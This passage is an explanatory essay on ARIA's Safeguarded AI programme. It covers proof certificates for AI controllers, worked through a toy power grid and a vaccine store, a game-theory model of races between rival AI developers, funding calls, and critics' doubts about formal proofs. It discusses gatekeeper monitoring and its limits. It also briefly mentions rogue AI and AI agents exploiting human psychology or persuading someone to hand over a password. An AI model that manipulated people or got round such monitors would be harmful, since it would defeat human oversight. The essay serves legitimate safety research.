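which is exactly the score at level 3. The sum works out in the same way at levels 1, 2 and 4, so the certificate is valid. The exact chance of a blackout is about 0.00009, just under the certified limit. Thinking of the right scores takes some ingenuity, but anyone can check them with four short sums.

Now suppose that the real chance of a rise is 1 in 5, rather than the 1 in 11 in the world model. The proof contains no mistake, and the verifier still accepts it, but the real chance of a blackout is about 0.3%, nearly 30 times the certified limit.

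One defence is to use a range instead of a single number. If engineers know only that the chance of a rise is no more than 1 in 11, the certificate still works, because a lower chance of a rise makes the average next score lower. Dalrymple wanted a modelling language that could handle both ordinary probabilities and ranges like this, for cases where nobody has a good basis for choosing one number. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in a similar way. The verifier would check everything that people might plausibly do, so the model would not have to predict which they will do. However, a wider range can weaken the guarantee. If the engineers can't rule out a 1 in 2 chance of a rise, the risk of a blackout could be as high as 20%, and no valid certificate can guarantee a limit of 0.0001.

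A promise about all future time is also hard to keep. The toy certificate covers one fault, from start to finish. After 10,000 separate faults like it, the chance of at least one blackout would be about 59%, and if faults continued forever, a blackout would be certain. One solution in the May 2024 paper is to deploy the AI for a limited period, then verify it again or move to a safe mode.

Finally, the certificate assumes that the sensors report the true state of the grid and that the computer runs exactly the controller that the verifier checked. The thesis lists software to ensure the second assumption, but only as a "stretch goal".

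### What certificates could do at the time

A real grid has a continuous range of states, so nobody can check them one by one. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) developed a method for checking small systems. They trained one neural network to control the system and another to produce the risk score. A verifier then divided the range of states into small cells and checked the conditions at a finite set of points, with enough margin to cover the states in between. Whenever it found a violation, both networks trained again with that example.

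They required the system to reach a target as well as stay safe, so the average score had to fall by at least a fixed amount at every step. In their first experiment, the highest success rates they could prove were 93.3% for a simple system moving in two dimensions, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum under random disturbances, and 90.4% for steering around two obstacles. In a second experiment, which started from less thoroughly trained controllers, they proved 96.7% for the two-dimensional system. Even that result allowed a failure rate of about 3%, hundreds of times higher than the 0.01% in ARIA's sample specification. The proofs also assumed that the equations of motion and the distribution of the random disturbances were known.

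Larger tasks were harder. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023), an AI had to cross a building of nine rooms without touching the walls. The earlier method could not certify the whole journey, so the new one split it into three stages and certified each separately. But the proven success rates for the stages have to be multiplied together. The rate for moving from the first room to one of its neighbours was 75.1%, and three stages at that rate would give only about 42% for the whole journey. The controllers may well have done better than the researchers could prove, and in the plotted runs they never touched a wall.

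*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extended the approach to systems that change continuously instead of in steps. One of its examples was again a pendulum with random disturbances. A pendulum's state has only two variables, its angle and speed, while a national grid's has many thousands. ARIA was betting that AI would make it much easier to find certificates for systems of that size.

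### How much does "guaranteed" promise?

The May 2024 paper named this kind of design "guaranteed safe AI". Dalrymple and colleagues credit the UK's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark realised how similar their research plans were.

In the paper's formal definition, a guaranteed safe system has four parts. The AI's policy chooses actions based on its past observations and actions. The world model takes a state and an action and gives a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the policy and world model together. The verifier calculates or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range. In the toy grid, the number is the probability of a blackout and the permitted range is 0 to 0.0001.

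The paper grades the world model, specification and verifier by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest grade | A grade in between | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts fully audit | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
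| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to define | 7: everything people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier | 0: gives no number | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a firm limit on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to read |

ARIA's gatekeeper would score roughly 3 for its world model, 5 for its specification and 9 for its verifier. AI writes the specification in pieces, and people audit it. A verifier scores 9 if it puts a firm limit on the probability of failure.

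The scheme defines "guaranteed" broadly enough to include an estimate that would become correct only with unlimited computing time. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at grade 8 or above, but a revised version of ARIA's thesis, later in 2024, accepted grades 7 to 9 for the machine-learning work. A grade 7 verifier concentrates its search on likely failures and would eventually cover everything, but it gives no indication of how much it has covered so far. ARIA also changed the thesis's subtitle from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "constructing safety by design". The change opened the programme to methods more likely to work on large systems, but weakened the promise that had set the programme apart from testing.

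The approach has other advantages that don't depend on reaching the highest grades. Regulators and the public can more easily challenge assumptions that are written down. Most of the cost may also come early. Developers have to repeat expensive tests for each new model, but once they have a good specification and good tools, checking another system against it should be cheaper. Some useful applications, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, need only simple specifications. Another of the paper's examples is replacing old, insecure software with verified code, which is similar to the cybersecurity work that ARIA made a priority in May 2026.

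### Three doubts, three strands

ARIA divided the programme into three strands, and Dalrymple gave each of them a sceptical claim to refute.

The tooling strand, called "Scaffolding" in the thesis, addressed the claim that nobody can write a formal definition of safety for a system that operates outside a computer. Its researchers would build the modelling language, the verifier and software for experts who were not mathematicians. They would work in public and release open-source code, partly so that organisations in different countries could check one another's certificates. ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards* shows that the first call for proposals was for the mathematical theory behind these tools.

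The machine-learning strand addressed the claim that training an AI to provably meet even a good specification would not be economically competitive. The test was to train a controller for an important complex system, prove a limit on the controller's risk, and show that it beat uncertified controllers on both performance and resilience. The test would run in simulation, so it could show that a certified controller worked well but not that the world model was accurate. ARIA wanted a single institution to do the work under tight security, because a method for making AI reliably follow any specification would also help someone who wanted it to follow a harmful one.

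The applications strand addressed the claim that nobody would use such systems even if they worked, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. Refuting this claim required an organisation to use a certified system in its real operations. After feedback on the first version of the thesis, ARIA moved the call for applications from last to second, so that future users could influence the tools from the start.

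Dalrymple thought that success in any one strand would make the programme worthwhile, and that success in all three would reveal a path to safe, very powerful AI. The second claim is a big step from the applications described in the thesis. Scientists should already understand these well, small differences at the start shouldn't ruin the predictions, and an existing method should provide a baseline. Electricity grids meet these criteria fairly well, but many of the worries that led to the programme concern general-purpose agents that write emails, browse the web and negotiate with people, which don't meet them. Even complete success on a grid would leave open whether anyone could write an adequate world model for such agents.

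The thesis ends its plans with a short list of questions Dalrymple was still trying to answer. One was whether ARIA could find or attract strong enough participants in the UK for the machine-learning strand, which ARIA later cancelled.

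## 2024: ARIA's argument that rivals could agree on safer designs

In his thesis, Dalrymple argued that rivals could agree to use only certified AI, despite the pressure to compete, if safe designs could succeed soon enough and earn enough in the meantime. His targets were for these designs to make the danger from rogue AI acceptably small in under 15 years, and until then to earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would earn. If scientists around the world came to believe that both were possible, he expected a "new, cooperative Nash equilibrium". In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

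An appendix to the thesis backs this up with a small game. The numbers are simple enough to check by hand.

### The rules of the game

Two players, which could be companies or countries, each choose a safe design or a mainstream one. One wins the race to very powerful AI. The winner's design determines the chance of an accident, meaning a catastrophe that ruins both players. Dalrymple gives a score of 0 to an accident and 1 to winning with a mainstream AI that works as intended.

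| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an accident if a safe design wins | 0.6% |
| Chance of an accident if a mainstream design wins | 50% |
| Chance that a safe player beats a mainstream one | 5% |
| Chance of winning when both make the same choice | 50% |
| Share of the winner's value that the loser keeps if a mainstream design wins | 10% |
| Share the loser keeps if a safe design wins | 99% |
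| Restricted period, when players use very powerful AI only inside safe designs | 10 years |
| Share of mainstream AI's economic value earned during that period | 16.9% |
| Annual discount rate | 5.33% |

The 99% reflects Dalrymple's assumption that whoever built safe AI would share the benefits internationally. The discount rate measures how much less players care about later income. He took it from the US central bank's interest rate at the time.

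At that rate, income in ten years' time counts for 1/1.0533¹⁰, or about 59.5%, of the same income today. If yearly income is constant, everything after year ten therefore makes up 59.5% of the total value and the first ten years make up 40.5%. The safe path keeps all of the later income and 16.9% of the earlier income:

0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.663

So ten years of restraint reduces the total by about a third, leaving 66%. Very little of that 66% comes from the restricted period. If safe designs earned nothing for those ten years, 59.5% of the total would remain.

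### Two stable outcomes

A player's expected score in each of the four cases is:

- Both choose safe designs: 0.994 × (0.5 × 0.663 + 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.663) ≈ 0.66.
- The player chooses mainstream and the rival safe: 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.99 × 0.663 ≈ 0.51.
- The player chooses safe and the rival mainstream: 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08.
- Both choose mainstream designs: 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.28.

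All four are consistent with the thesis. Each player does best by matching the rival's choice. If the rival chooses a safe design, a safe design yields 0.66 and a mainstream one 0.51, whereas if the rival chooses mainstream, the yields are 0.08 and 0.28. Both matching pairs are therefore stable, although both players prefer the safe pair.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather share the stag and goes after a hare only if he fears the other will. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states for superintelligence has the same structure, which it calls a trust dilemma.

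The payoffs also determine how much each player must trust its rival to choose a safe design. Choosing a safe design gains a player 0.15 if the rival does too and loses it 0.20 otherwise. If p is the probability that the rival chooses a safe design, the choice is worthwhile only if 0.15p > 0.20(1 − p), which means p must be above about 57%.

Better technology can lower that figure but can't remove the need for trust. Suppose safe designs cost nothing and kept all of mainstream AI's value. A player who chose one against a mainstream rival would expect only about 0.10, compared with 0.28 for joining the race, because the safe player would still lose 95% of the time.

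### When mainstream AI looks less dangerous

The 50% accident risk matters far more than most of the other numbers. Call it q. If both players choose safe designs, each expects 0.656 whatever q is. A player who switches to mainstream while the rival stays safe expects 0.95(1 − q) + 0.033. The two are equal when

1 − q = (0.656 − 0.033) / 0.95 ≈ 0.656,

so q is about 34%. Below that, each player does better with a mainstream design whatever the rival does, even though both would prefer the safe pair. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to stay safe would unravel unless something outside the game enforced it.

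| Accident risk of mainstream AI | Both safe | Mainstream against safe | Safe against mainstream | Both mainstream | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.44 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.28 | Stag hunt |
| 95% | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | No conflict |

Above about 93%, a safe design is the best choice even against a rival that chooses a mainstream one, so no one needs to trust anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same pattern in a more realistic game, in which two firms can speed up or pause at any time. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the main kind they study. When it is moderate, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

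Progress in making mainstream AI safer can destroy the agreement. When mainstream designs carry a 20% accident risk, both players choose them, even though they could have had a risk of 0.6%.

The one-third threshold also depends on how patient the players are. The thesis's chart of outcomes at different accident risks uses a discount rate of 1%, while its main payoffs use 5.33%. At 1%, players lose much less by holding back and would do so once the accident risk reached about 9%, so the agreement looks much sturdier. A company whose investors wanted a 10% annual return would hold back only if it believed the accident risk was at least 52%, so it would defect even at Dalrymple's 50%.

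The game also works against cooperation by scoring an accident as 0, which makes a catastrophe no worse than never earning anything from AI. If an accident scored −1 and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall from 34% to about 17%. At −9 it would be about 4%. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with a simpler game in which the alternative to racing is to build nothing. There the threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. Anyone who thinks an accident could kill everybody should therefore find agreement easier to reach than it would be with Dalrymple's numbers.

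Rivals can sometimes cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma. Dalrymple's players choose only once, but real rivals meet repeatedly and can punish a broken promise. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that the threat of punishment can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. The threat is of little use, though, if the first defector wins the race for good.

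### The 15-year and 5% targets

If the restricted period lasts exactly 15 years and earnings are 5%, the safe path keeps only about 49% of the value. Two safe players would each expect 0.48, and one who defected would expect 0.50, so the limits Dalrymple set are slightly too loose for his own game. The time limit matters far more than the earnings, because the restricted period could last at most about 14 years with earnings of 5% and 13 years with none.

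He cared about what players would believe as well as what was true. In a revised version of the thesis from later in 2024, he estimated that people then expected the safe route to take 30 years and earn 3% of mainstream AI's value along the way. With those numbers, each player would rather have both race (0.28) than both hold back (0.23), which the thesis calls deadlock. He hoped a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, although he thought the reality would be better still.

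Those beliefs barely produce a stag hunt. Two safe players would each expect 0.53, and a defector 0.50. A player would need to be about 87% sure that the rival will cooperate, because mutual cooperation gains so little and cooperating alone loses so much. The threshold falls to 57% only if the players come to believe the ten-year figure. ARIA could have met its goal for public opinion and still left the two sides too suspicious to agree.

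The length of the restricted period is also the least certain number. It covers the time needed both to build safe designs and to make the world robust against rogue AI. Under the game's assumptions, the players can release unrestricted AI safely after those years and collect its full value. If the work took 18 years instead of 10, with the other figures unchanged, mutual restraint would no longer be stable.

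### Would real rivals play this game?

Dalrymple defended using such a simple model on the grounds that the main considerations already appear in the simplest possible framework. That is a fair reason to use it to show that agreement is possible, but a weaker one for using it to judge whether agreement is likely.

Having only two players makes trust easier. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses two, on the grounds that few countries have the computing power and talent for superintelligence. But *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises, reports races between companies, between state-backed companies, and between states. If one defector can spoil an agreement, and a player has five rivals who are each 90% likely to keep their word, the chance that all five do is 59%, barely above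 the 57% the player needs.

Dalrymple's players are also evenly matched, so the game can't produce an outcome that Roussel and colleagues found when they let one state lead. In some cases, the leader prefers to pause while the trailing state races, because the leader's pause gives the trailing state a chance to catch up.

Cooperation also requires each side to know what the other is doing. Rivals could check one another's proof certificates, perhaps with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a claim is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Dalrymple admitted that these proofs need a lot of computing power. The checks would also cover only the systems a rival chose to show, and would miss a second, uncertified system in a data centre nobody knew about. Fudenberg and Koh show that the longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before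 its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement.

The argument also depends on both players believing in the same accident risk. Suppose one thinks it is 50% and the other thinks it is 20%. The optimist chooses a mainstream design whatever the other player does. The pessimist, knowing this, does the same, because a payoff of 0.28 is better than 0.08. One optimist is enough to start a race, so persuading most of the world's scientists would not be sufficient if the leaders of one large company or country disagreed.

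Dalrymple called the 50% figure "minimally confident" and did not base it on evidence. His rule picks the probability that minimizes the largest possible error. A guess of 50% can be wrong by at most 50 percentage points, whereas a guess of 20% could be wrong by 80. He said he was not simply counting two outcomes and giving each half. His rule depends on how far apart outcomes are in value, so splitting "accident" into several equally bad kinds would not raise the probability.

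Even so, the rule is for someone who knows nothing, and players deciding whether to give up a third of AI's value will look for evidence. Dalrymple did not apply the rule to safe designs, for which he used 0.6% without explaining the figure. That choice matters little, since mutual restraint remains stable until the accident risk of safe designs reaches about 24%. Its stability depends much more on the 50% figure. Roussel and colleagues chose a 15% risk of catastrophe for their game after reviewing surveys of AI researchers. In Dalrymple's game, a 15% risk produces a prisoner's dilemma unless the restricted period is shorter than about three and a half years.

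Early readers paid more attention to the thesis's aim than to its numbers. The post *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* welcomed the thesis, reproduced its chart of the game, and called the plan the most credible alternative to today's models, but did not test the assumptions.

The most damaging criticism came from Dalrymple himself, after he left ARIA. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he said that an agreement to slow the most advanced AI was no longer feasible. One of his reasons was a reported Chinese effort to make advanced chips without foreign equipment, which gave China more reason to think it could win a race. The other was that he now thought mainstream AI was turning out fairly well behaved, and he put the overall chance of doom below 5%. He said coordination would be "very easy" if everyone knew the risk was 50% or more, but they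 did not believe that. In his own game, with an accident risk of 5% and his other figures from 2024, restraint would be stable only if it lasted less than a year. Ammann, his successor at ARIA, wrote in May 2026 that timely international consensus had become less likely.

His pessimism may be premature, because in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. We would expect this in a stag hunt, where each player wants to hold back if the others will. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same thing before defecting, since they also prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection.

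## 2024 to 2025: ARIA's first projects and the dispute over proofs about the real world

ARIA began funding work on the gatekeeper in 2024. Between April 2024 and June 2025 it published six calls for proposals, which together offered £45.5m of the programme's £59m. In the same period, critics argued that nobody could prove much of importance about the real world. One of the first projects soon ran into some of the difficulties they described.

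### What ARIA planned to buy

The figures below come from ARIA's calls for theory, applications, sociotechnical and platform teams, and from its machine-learning calls of April and June 2025.

| Strand | Call date | Money offered | Teams sought | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling: theory | 11 April 2024 | Up to £3.5m | 10 to 16 | The mathematics of a language for writing world models, specifications and proof certificates |
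| Applications, first phase | 7 August 2024 | £5.4m | About 10 | Test problems, data or simulators, users' requirements and a plausible route to real use |
| Tooling: sociotechnical | 15 October 2024 | £3.4m | 2 to 6 | Ways for people to agree on specifications and acceptable risks, and to govern the organisations involved |
| Tooling: platform | 11 February 2025 | £14.2m | 3 to 6 | Software that stores models, checks proofs and lets experts work with AI assistants |
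| Machine learning, first phase | 2 April 2025 | £1m | Up to 5 | A full proposal for running the strand |
| Machine learning, second phase | 25 June 2025 | £18m | 1 nonprofit | AI that helps write world models, reasons from them, checks safety and trains controllers |

ARIA also planned to spend £1.9m on a second phase of theory, £1m on studying the effects of these systems on society, and £8.4m or £8.2m on a second phase of applications (the call gives both figures). That brings the total to just under £57m. All of these are sums that ARIA offered or planned, and the amounts it awarded and spent may differ.

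The timetable was tight. The platform teams were due to start in June 2025 and had 27 months to write the core software, but the theory teams would not deliver a complete definition of the language until September 2026. For the first 15 months, the programmers would be collecting requirements and building prototypes for a language that was still changing. ARIA reduced the risk by reviewing each platform team after a year and stopping any that had no viable way forward. The nonprofit that won the £18m would maintain the finished code from late summer 2027, so the tooling strand also depended on an organisation that did not yet exist. ARIA cancelled the £18m award in late 2025.

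ARIA left verified software out of its applications call. It wrote that verified software was highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper, but excluded it because the AI community already saw it as possible and valuable. This was a sensible way to avoid funding work that other funders or companies might have paid for anyway. The choice looks odd in hindsight because ARIA made verified software for cybersecurity its main application less than two years later.

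### Why the £18m came with conditions

ARIA still feared that methods from the machine-learning strand would also help people with harmful aims. An AI that models a power grid well enough to keep it running could help an attacker work out how to bring it down. So ARIA cared almost as much about who would control the results as about who could produce them.

The winner had to be a nonprofit based in the UK, with a diverse board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing its AI served society. Companies and universities could not run the strand themselves, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security, but they could set up an affiliated nonprofit with its own board and legal structure. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6m from other funders. They could use up to 40 pages to answer nine questions about the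 organisation, but only 10 pages for the five technical questions.

Staff would work in a secure environment, with measures to prevent leaks of model weights, the numbers a network learns in training. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* extends this protection to most concrete ideas for algorithms and recommends trade secrets over patents for most inventions.

This resembles MIRI's secrecy, but outsiders could have checked more of the work. The verifier was to be open source, so anyone with a certificate, a world model and a specification could have run it without knowing how the secret AI had found the proof. Outsiders still could not have judged whether the secret methods were as dangerous as ARIA feared, or whether another team could have found them more cheaply.

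The conditions also made the award hard to win. Each first-phase team had one or two full-time staff and three and a half months to plan a new institution, find a chief executive, attract donors and design a research programme. ARIA funded "a handful" of teams and warned from the start that it might not award the £18m to anyone. Settling the governance before the technology existed was reasonable, because a board is hard to impose on a successful organisation later. But it meant applicants spent most of their effort planning how to control a capability that nobody had yet shown to be feasible.

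### Three attempts to extend the mathematics

ARIA funded 22 theory projects, more than the 16 it had allowed for. If the budget stayed at £3.5m, they received about £160,000 each on average. ARIA hoped the projects would together do for uncertain knowledge what Edgar Codd's 1970 theory of databases did for business records. Codd's theory led to SQL, the language programmers still use to query most databases. But the teams worked with very different kinds of mathematics, and one lead author would have to combine their results into a single dissertation-length document.

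Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham leads a project called "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic". A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average, such as the risk score in the barrier certificate for the toy power grid. That certificate can show a blackout is unlikely, but engineers also need to prove other claims, such as that the grid recovers after every fault. Temporal logic is a formal language for such claims, with symbols for "always", "eventually" and "until".

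The toy grid can show how a certificate of recovery works. As before, stress at levels 1 to 4 rises by one level each minute with probability 1/11 and falls by one with probability 10/11. Now suppose that new faults can raise the stress from level 0 to level 1, and that after a blackout, at level 5, engineers bring it down to level 4 with probability 10/11 each minute. This time, let the score simply be the stress level. At levels 1 to 4 the average change per minute is

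(1/11) × 1 − (10/11) × 1 = −9/11,

and at level 5 it is −10/11. A score that starts at 5 or less and falls by at least 9/11 a minute on average would eventually drop below zero if the grid never returned to level 0. Stress can't be negative, so the grid must return to level 0 with probability 1, however many faults occur. The same argument limits the average recovery time to 5 ÷ (9/11), or about 6.1 minutes, even after a blackout.

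This certificate doesn't limit the number of blackouts. In this version of the grid they keep happening forever, and the grid recovers from every one. A good specification would require recovery and limit how often blackouts occur. Temporal logic lets engineers state both requirements in one formula.

Alessandro Abate's team at the University of Oxford works on "formal certification of AI agents in the world". A certificate has to cover an agent together with its surroundings, because a controller that is safe in one building may be unsafe in another. Suppose an AI must keep a vaccine store between 2°C and 8°C. Let d be the difference from 5°C, so that the store is safe while d is between −3 and 3. In the world model,

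d after one hour = 1.1d − u + w,

where u is the correction made by a neural network and w is the effect of the weather and the door. Its developers trained the network to apply u = 0.6d, and a verifier has proved that it is never off by more than 0.1 anywhere in the safe range. An hour later, the store can therefore be no further from 5°C than

0.5 × |d| + 0.1 + |w|.

If w is never more than 1.4 degrees in either direction, a store that starts in the safe range will be at most 1.5 + 0.1 + 1.4 = 3 degrees from 5°C after an hour. That is still within the safe range, so the same sum applies to every later hour.

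The proof depends on a fact about the network (the 0.1) and a fact about the building (the 1.4). For the first, ARIA asked in its theory call for a language that could handle a network of 100 million adjustable numbers without treating it as a black box. A network that size is large for formal verification but tiny next to a leading model. The second fact has to come from measurement, and much of the dispute between ARIA's supporters and critics was about such facts.

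David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK leads "Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI". Category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things connect and combine, represents connections as arrows. A double category has two kinds of arrow. When it describes systems, one kind can represent joining parts into a larger whole, and the other replacing a detailed model with a simpler one. The theory sets out when someone can simplify the parts before joining them and still reach valid conclusions about the whole.

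This could save a lot of work. A supply chain with ten stages and 100 possible states at each has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combined states, far too many to check one by one. If engineers set limits on what passes from each stage to the next, such as requiring boxes to leave the warehouse at between 3°C and 6°C, the verifier can check each stage separately, which takes about 1,000 checks. However, the limits have to match. A lorry certificate that holds only for boxes arriving at 5°C or less can't be combined with a warehouse certificate that allows 6°C. In its platform call, ARIA asked for fast software to carry out calculations from this theory, so it wanted more than academic papers.

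All three projects were still active when ARIA updated *Funded projects* in 2026, while at least seven other theory projects had closed. ARIA judged the theory teams on whether other teams used their work and on goals the theory teams had proposed, which ARIA expected to be mostly theoretical. Success by these measures would be evidence that the tooling could be built but would not show that a world model was accurate or that anyone would use it.

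### What happened in the drug industry

The SAILS project tested the idea in the drug industry. HASH, a software startup, leads the project with computer scientists at Oxford, according to HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025). During 2025 the team held more than 100 interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 drug companies and related businesses. It then modeled their processes mathematically and looked for places where a gatekeeper would be useful. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* reports the results.

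One of the six uses it describes is keeping medicines at the right temperature in transit. Companies now put a monitor in the shipment and investigate if the temperature has gone out of range. An AI would forecast the problem and reroute or pause the shipment before it happened. The world model would need to include the expected conditions on each leg, the alternative routes, how quickly the product spoils, and the stock available to replace it. HASH cites an estimate that temperature problems cost the industry more than US$35bn a year.

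The proposed safety rules left much work to do. One forbids the AI from ever recommending an action that increases the risk of a temperature problem, which would rule out a detour that slightly increased the risk to one box in order to save a hundred others. Another requires the AI to always detect such problems correctly. No verifier could certify this for a sensor that sometimes fails, so someone would have to replace "always" with a probability. A third forbids the AI from diverting medicine from a high-priority destination to a lower-priority one, which requires someone to rank the patients.

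Access to data was the most consistent obstacle. Some machines stored their records only locally, and suppliers were often unable or unwilling to share theirs. Experts also made important decisions using knowledge that nobody had written down. HASH created realistic synthetic data to build prototypes, but acknowledged that only real data could properly validate them.

Many interviewees wanted to approve and edit an AI's decisions and did not want full automation soon. When they could not see the reasoning behind a recommendation, they often repeated the analysis by hand. HASH therefore expected companies to start by joining up their data, then add monitoring and forecasts, and only later let an AI recommend or take actions. The early steps may be worth paying for, but they don't need a proof certificate, so a company could take them and never buy a gatekeeper.

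By the end of 2025 SAILS had produced models, synthetic data and a list of promising uses, and it planned to run pilots in 2026. HASH sells software for this market, so its estimates of the benefits deserve some caution. Its account of the obstacles is more convincing because the company had a commercial reason to play them down.

### Can a proof cover the real world?

Andrew Dickson would have expected the difficulties that HASH found. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, published in August 2024, he pointed out that formal verification draws conclusions from a complete set of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to one. He argued that even with all the rules, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough for a strong guarantee. He found it puzzling that leading supporters of formal verification for AI had mostly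 dismissed limits that engineers had understood for decades.

Knowing the laws of particle physics doesn't solve the first problem, because nobody can calculate from them how a patient will respond to a drug. Human behaviour is even harder to model. A contributor to the online discussion *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* doubted that probabilities were suitable for it, or for unique events such as the end of humanity, and suggested planning for the worst case instead.

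Safety is also harder to prove when an AI agent uses the open internet. Programmers can sometimes prove that a program resists a defined class of attacks, because they know its code. To prove that an AI agent will never damage anyone else's software, they would need a description of every system it might contact, including faults that nobody has discovered, because even an ordinary request could crash a badly written server.

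Hatfield-Dodds (2024) made a similar argument, but said that formal verification was likeable and that a mixture of approaches was best. *Formal Verification is Overrated* objected to papers that promised too much, because after proving something about a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches the world. In the vaccine store, the arithmetic is indisputable, but the 1.4 degrees is an assumption that can become false if a delivery driver leaves the door open.

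Critics also worried that a specification could leave out something important. An AI that always kept vaccines within the correct temperature limits might still send them to the wrong clinic. One commenter on a later post asked how anyone would write a specification that stopped an AI from exploiting human psychology.

Nora Ammann, then the technical specialist on ARIA's programme, answered the critics in early 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argued that their objections don't undermine the case for serious investment in the approach, though she did not claim that it would definitely work or remove every risk from AI.

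### Choosing problems that people already understand

One answer to Dickson is to avoid the problems he describes. ARIA's thesis had already limited applications to systems that scientists understand and can predict, but ARIA did not apply this limit very strictly. Its applications call also listed weather prediction, epidemics and robots working among people as possible areas.

Good engineering can also simplify an unfamiliar problem. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the example of DNA synthesisers in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board can list the sequences it has approved, and a gatekeeper can block all others. The proof then only has to show that the machine keeps to the list, while the board judges which sequences are safe for humans. However, researchers can't make a new sequence until the board has approved it, and the board may make mistakes.

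For narrow tasks, this largely meets the objections about missing science and starting conditions, but it does not help with general-purpose agents that talk to people or use the open internet. Hatfield-Dodds, who had been offered co-authorship of the 2024 paper but did not believe its core claims, complained in a comment that supporters discussed closed, well-understood systems when asked whether guarantees were feasible, and powerful general AI when asked why guarantees mattered. Different people often made the two arguments, but the complaint fairly describes ARIA's programme, which used the danger from very advanced AI to justify work on grids and supply chains.

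Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would fit within these limits. ARIA's target of billions of pounds for each application did not indicate that share.

### Allowing for what nobody knows

Ammann's main technical reply is to give the world model a range instead of an exact figure, the same defence that worked for the toy grid. If the real value always falls within the range, the proof still holds. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation.

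This is a strong answer to the objection about starting conditions. The proof for the vaccine store holds for any starting temperature between 2°C and 8°C, so nobody has to measure that temperature precisely. The answer is weaker for systems like the weather, where a tiny initial uncertainty grows until almost any outcome is possible.

It also helps where the science is incomplete, because engineers may know the limits of a process they can't predict in detail. Applied to people, it resembles the worst-case planning suggested for human behaviour.

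As with the toy grid, though, a range can be too wide to prove anything useful. If the weather and the door could change the vaccine store's temperature by 2 degrees an hour, the same calculation would allow a rise from 8°C to 8.6°C, and the proof would fail. A model that allowed people to do anything would be accurate, but hardly any plan involving people would pass. Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that anyone could find ranges both wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful.

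That goes too far for simple physical systems, where engineers already work with safety margins. Ammann points to passenger aviation, railways and self-driving vehicles as fields where such methods are or soon will be useful. For human psychology, neither Ammann nor her critics had an example of a workable range, and the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to rely on one.

### Watching for a false assumption

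The third reply is that even if the world model is wrong, the gatekeeper's monitor and backup controller should limit the damage. ARIA included this kind of monitoring in its plans for the platform.

Suppose the vaccine store is at 5°C when a driver leaves the door open, which adds 2 degrees an hour. The world model puts the temperature after one hour at no more than 6.5°C. A sensor reading of 7.1°C would still be safe for the vaccines, but it would prove that an assumption has failed. The staff would then have an hour to close the door before the store could reach about 8.2°C.

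Monitoring therefore deals well with unproved assumptions when failures develop slowly, the sensors measure the right thing and a safe backup exists. It is much less useful when the first sign of trouble is the harm itself. For example, an AI agent can't take back a message that has already persuaded someone to hand over a password.

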